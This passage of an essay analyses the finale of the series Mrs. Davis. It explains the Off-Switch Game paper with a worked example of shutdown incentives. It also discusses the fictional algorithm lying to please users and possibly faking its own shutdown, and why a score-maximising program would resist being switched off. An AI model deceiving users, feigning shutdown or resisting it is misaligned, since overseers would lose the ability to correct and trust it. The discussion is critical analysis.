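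It is alarming for one person to make this decision for billions, and Joy's permission hardly helps, since Joy gave the code away years ago. But once the algorithm has granted Simone her wish, she is deciding for everyone even if she doesn't use it. Nobody voted for the algorithm either. Still, she could have asked more people first.

### Repair instead of shutdown

The viewer on MetaFilter who wanted people to sanity-check the algorithm was proposing a middle course. Simone could have used her wish that way, for instance by wishing for the algorithm to stop lying or to clear its larger schemes with a panel of humans before starting them.

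Checking every task would be impractical. If four billion users each received one task a day, and each checker reviewed one a minute for eight hours a day, the job would need more than eight million checkers. A panel could instead review only plans that involved many people, deception or property damage. That would have caught the fake shaved-ice stand, the exploding jam and the Grail.

Checking would also have stopped Wiley's roller coaster. A cautious panel would surely refuse to let a program tell depressed people that it was about to kill them, even though this worked on him. Checking would do little about Simone's second reason, because people would have better grounds to trust a repaired algorithm and might depend on it more.

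### Autonomy, dependence and deception

Hernandez makes the case for switching off the algorithm in terms a child might use with a parent. In Looper's account of the filming, she says Simone is thanking the algorithm for what it has given people and then telling it "we got this now". But the montage shows people who are not yet managing on their own.

Queer Horror Movies says the montage leaves it unclear whether Simone chose rightly, but adds in a footnote that of course she did, because the users were addicts. Their confusion without the algorithm doesn't by itself prove that she was right. People are also lost when the electricity fails, and we don't conclude that they would be better off without it, though electricity, unlike the algorithm, doesn't decide how they spend the day. The New Republic's worry that users had lost even the wish for autonomy is more serious, because such people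 would never ask anyone to switch the algorithm off. Their contentment is therefore weak evidence that it should stay on. But this argument could be used to dismiss any happy user's opinion, including a well-considered one.

Lindelof expects people to recover quickly. He told the Los Angeles Times that someone who loses phone signal panics for ten minutes, and "right on the heels of the panic is relief." But losing signal is a mild test, because the phone's owner knows it will return. Gilpin was more cautious about Simone. She told Connolly that after losing Jay, it would make sense for Simone to turn to something else for instant comfort, "like an AI", and she compared Simone's new life to the first day out of rehab.

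The longer people rely on the algorithm, the worse a shutdown will be, so if Simone waits until nobody would suffer, she could wait for ever. She also may not be offered the chance to switch it off again.

The remaining reply is that the algorithm's gifts rest on deception. A separate Digital Trends review of the early episodes calls its comforting guidance "a high-tech form of gaslighting". This is true of some gifts and not others, and one way to tell them apart is to ask what survives when the person learns the truth. Dani explains the trick to Wiley almost as soon as he gets off the roller coaster, and he still believes that he is worthy. Celeste's belief that Monty is alive ends when she opens the piano. A user who treasures being the only person on the planet for the job would lose that on meeting another such user, but the widower would keep his piano. The meaning Mother Superior finds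 in the algorithm might survive the news about Buffalo Wild Wings, as Vulture's essay suggests, but Simone doesn't test this.

There are good reasons not to leave the algorithm running the world indefinitely. It lies when lying pleases people, it has no owner who could correct it, and its most elaborate project came from a mistake. But these reasons don't justify switching it off that afternoon without notice.

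The people who made the finale don't all agree that she was right. Harris told Den of Geek that he loves not knowing whether he agrees with her, and that by the end viewers aren't shouting for her to turn the algorithm off. McDorman told Connolly that Simone still thinks shutting it down is best "and a deal's a deal", but that we don't know whether that was good. Before the finale, Lindelof told the Los Angeles Times that he wanted someone to decide whether the algorithm should be on or off, "but man I hope she really turns it off!"

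### The Luddite and the pause

Lindelof said this to Merchant, who had compared Simone to the Luddites. Merchant reports that Lindelof and Hernandez lit up at the comparison. Lindelof thought the Luddites had wanted relief and "a reconnection to each other". He said that people today are resigned to their screens and no longer even argue that they could do without them.

Merchant also saw a parallel in an open letter that Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others had just signed, calling for a six-month halt to AI development. He doubted some of the signatories' motives, since Musk was working on his own chatbot, but he welcomed a rare moment when people could ask whether they wanted a technology at all, as well as whether it was good or bad.

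Neither comparison fits exactly. The Luddites acted in groups, against machines whose owners wanted to keep them, while Simone acts alone and with the machine's agreement. The letter asked companies to pause building more powerful systems, which would have left ChatGPT running. Simone shuts down a system that billions of people have already arranged their lives around, which is harder than refusing one that hasn't been built yet.

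### Why does the algorithm comply?

A program that tries to satisfy as many people as possible would normally have a reason to stay on. Suppose it scores one point for each satisfied user each day. Another day of running could earn it billions of points, while shutting down to please Simone would earn it one. That difference would be enough reason to refuse her, even if the program had no fear of death.

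Joy, who designed the algorithm, gives the simplest explanation for why it doesn't refuse to shut down. According to The Cinemaholic, she assures Simone that its design means it will shut down if that was the deal. On this account, it has a rule about keeping promises that overrides its score. Such a rule would make sense in a restaurant app, which has to honour its coupons even when they lose the restaurant money.

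Den of Geek also suggests that the algorithm trusts its harshest critic to judge its usefulness fairly. A similar idea appears in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), an AI research paper in which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell examined when a machine would have a reason to let a person switch it off. The machine is considering an action and aims to do what the person wants, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

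Suppose the machine estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0.

| What the machine does | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets an informed person decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A person who knows whether the action is good will allow it if it is good and press the switch if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. More generally, if U is the unknown value of the action, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the average of U or less than 0.

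The result depends on several assumptions. The machine must aim at the person's good, whatever that turns out to be, rather than at a fixed measure such as a rating. Waiting must carry no penalty, and the machine must not be able to mislead the person or disable the switch. The person must also know what is good and choose accordingly. If the person chooses wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 14e, so a machine with these beliefs would do better to switch itself off once the person is wrong more than about 43% of the time.

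The value of waiting depends just as much on how uncertain the machine is. If it were 95% sure that the action was good, acting at once would be worth 8.5, and waiting would be better only if the person made mistakes less than about 9.5% of the time. If it were certain, it would gain nothing by waiting.

In *Mrs. Davis*, the action would be to stay on. By the finale, Simone is unusually well informed, since she has met Joy, seen the pianos and heard the algorithm admit to lying. But she speaks for only one of the billions of people it serves, and she had already wished for the shutdown in the first episode, before she knew any of this. If someone will press the switch whatever the facts are, asking her is worth 0, the same as the machine switching itself off. The algorithm gains from Simone's judgement only if she might have changed her mind, and perhaps she could have in the last conversation.

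The algorithm also offered to be shut down in exchange for the Grail, whereas the machine in the off-switch game lets the person decide because the person may know better. Joy's explanation therefore fits the plot more closely, but a promise is a less useful safeguard than a machine's doubt about its own judgment, because a promise protects people only if someone has already persuaded the machine to make it.

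In the off-switch game, a person's opinion is valuable because it can still change what the machine does. The algorithm asks Simone for a rating from one to five, but her answer can't change anything because the program that would have learned from it is about to stop.

### The windmill

In Connolly's account of the final shot, the windmill is still turning after the last user has left. According to The Cinemaholic, it stops when he leaves and starts again only after Simone has gone.

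That timing allows for a sinister reading, in which the algorithm only pretended to shut down and came back when Simone was out of sight. It had told Celeste what she wanted to hear, and it may have done the same to Simone. Joy had said that it would keep its word, but The Cinemaholic points out that Joy wrote the code ten years ago and has kept her distance since. Digital Trends suggested that the algorithm might be rebooting in time for a second season, though none was made.

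A viewer on MetaFilter objected that this would make the windmill like a monster twitching a finger after the credits of a horror film, and asked why and how any surviving part of the algorithm would turn it. The algorithm has no body, and nobody is left on the bicycle. To deceive Simone, it would also have had to abandon billions of customers, at least for an afternoon, which would be odd for a program built to satisfy everyone.

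The other reading is that the wind is blowing. Harris left the choice to viewers, telling Connolly, "Now, make up your mind as to what you've just witnessed." Wind is the simpler explanation, because the algorithm had said it fixed the place. Whatever once kept the sails from moving was presumably gone, and the volunteers may have spent their shifts pedalling a windmill that could turn by itself.
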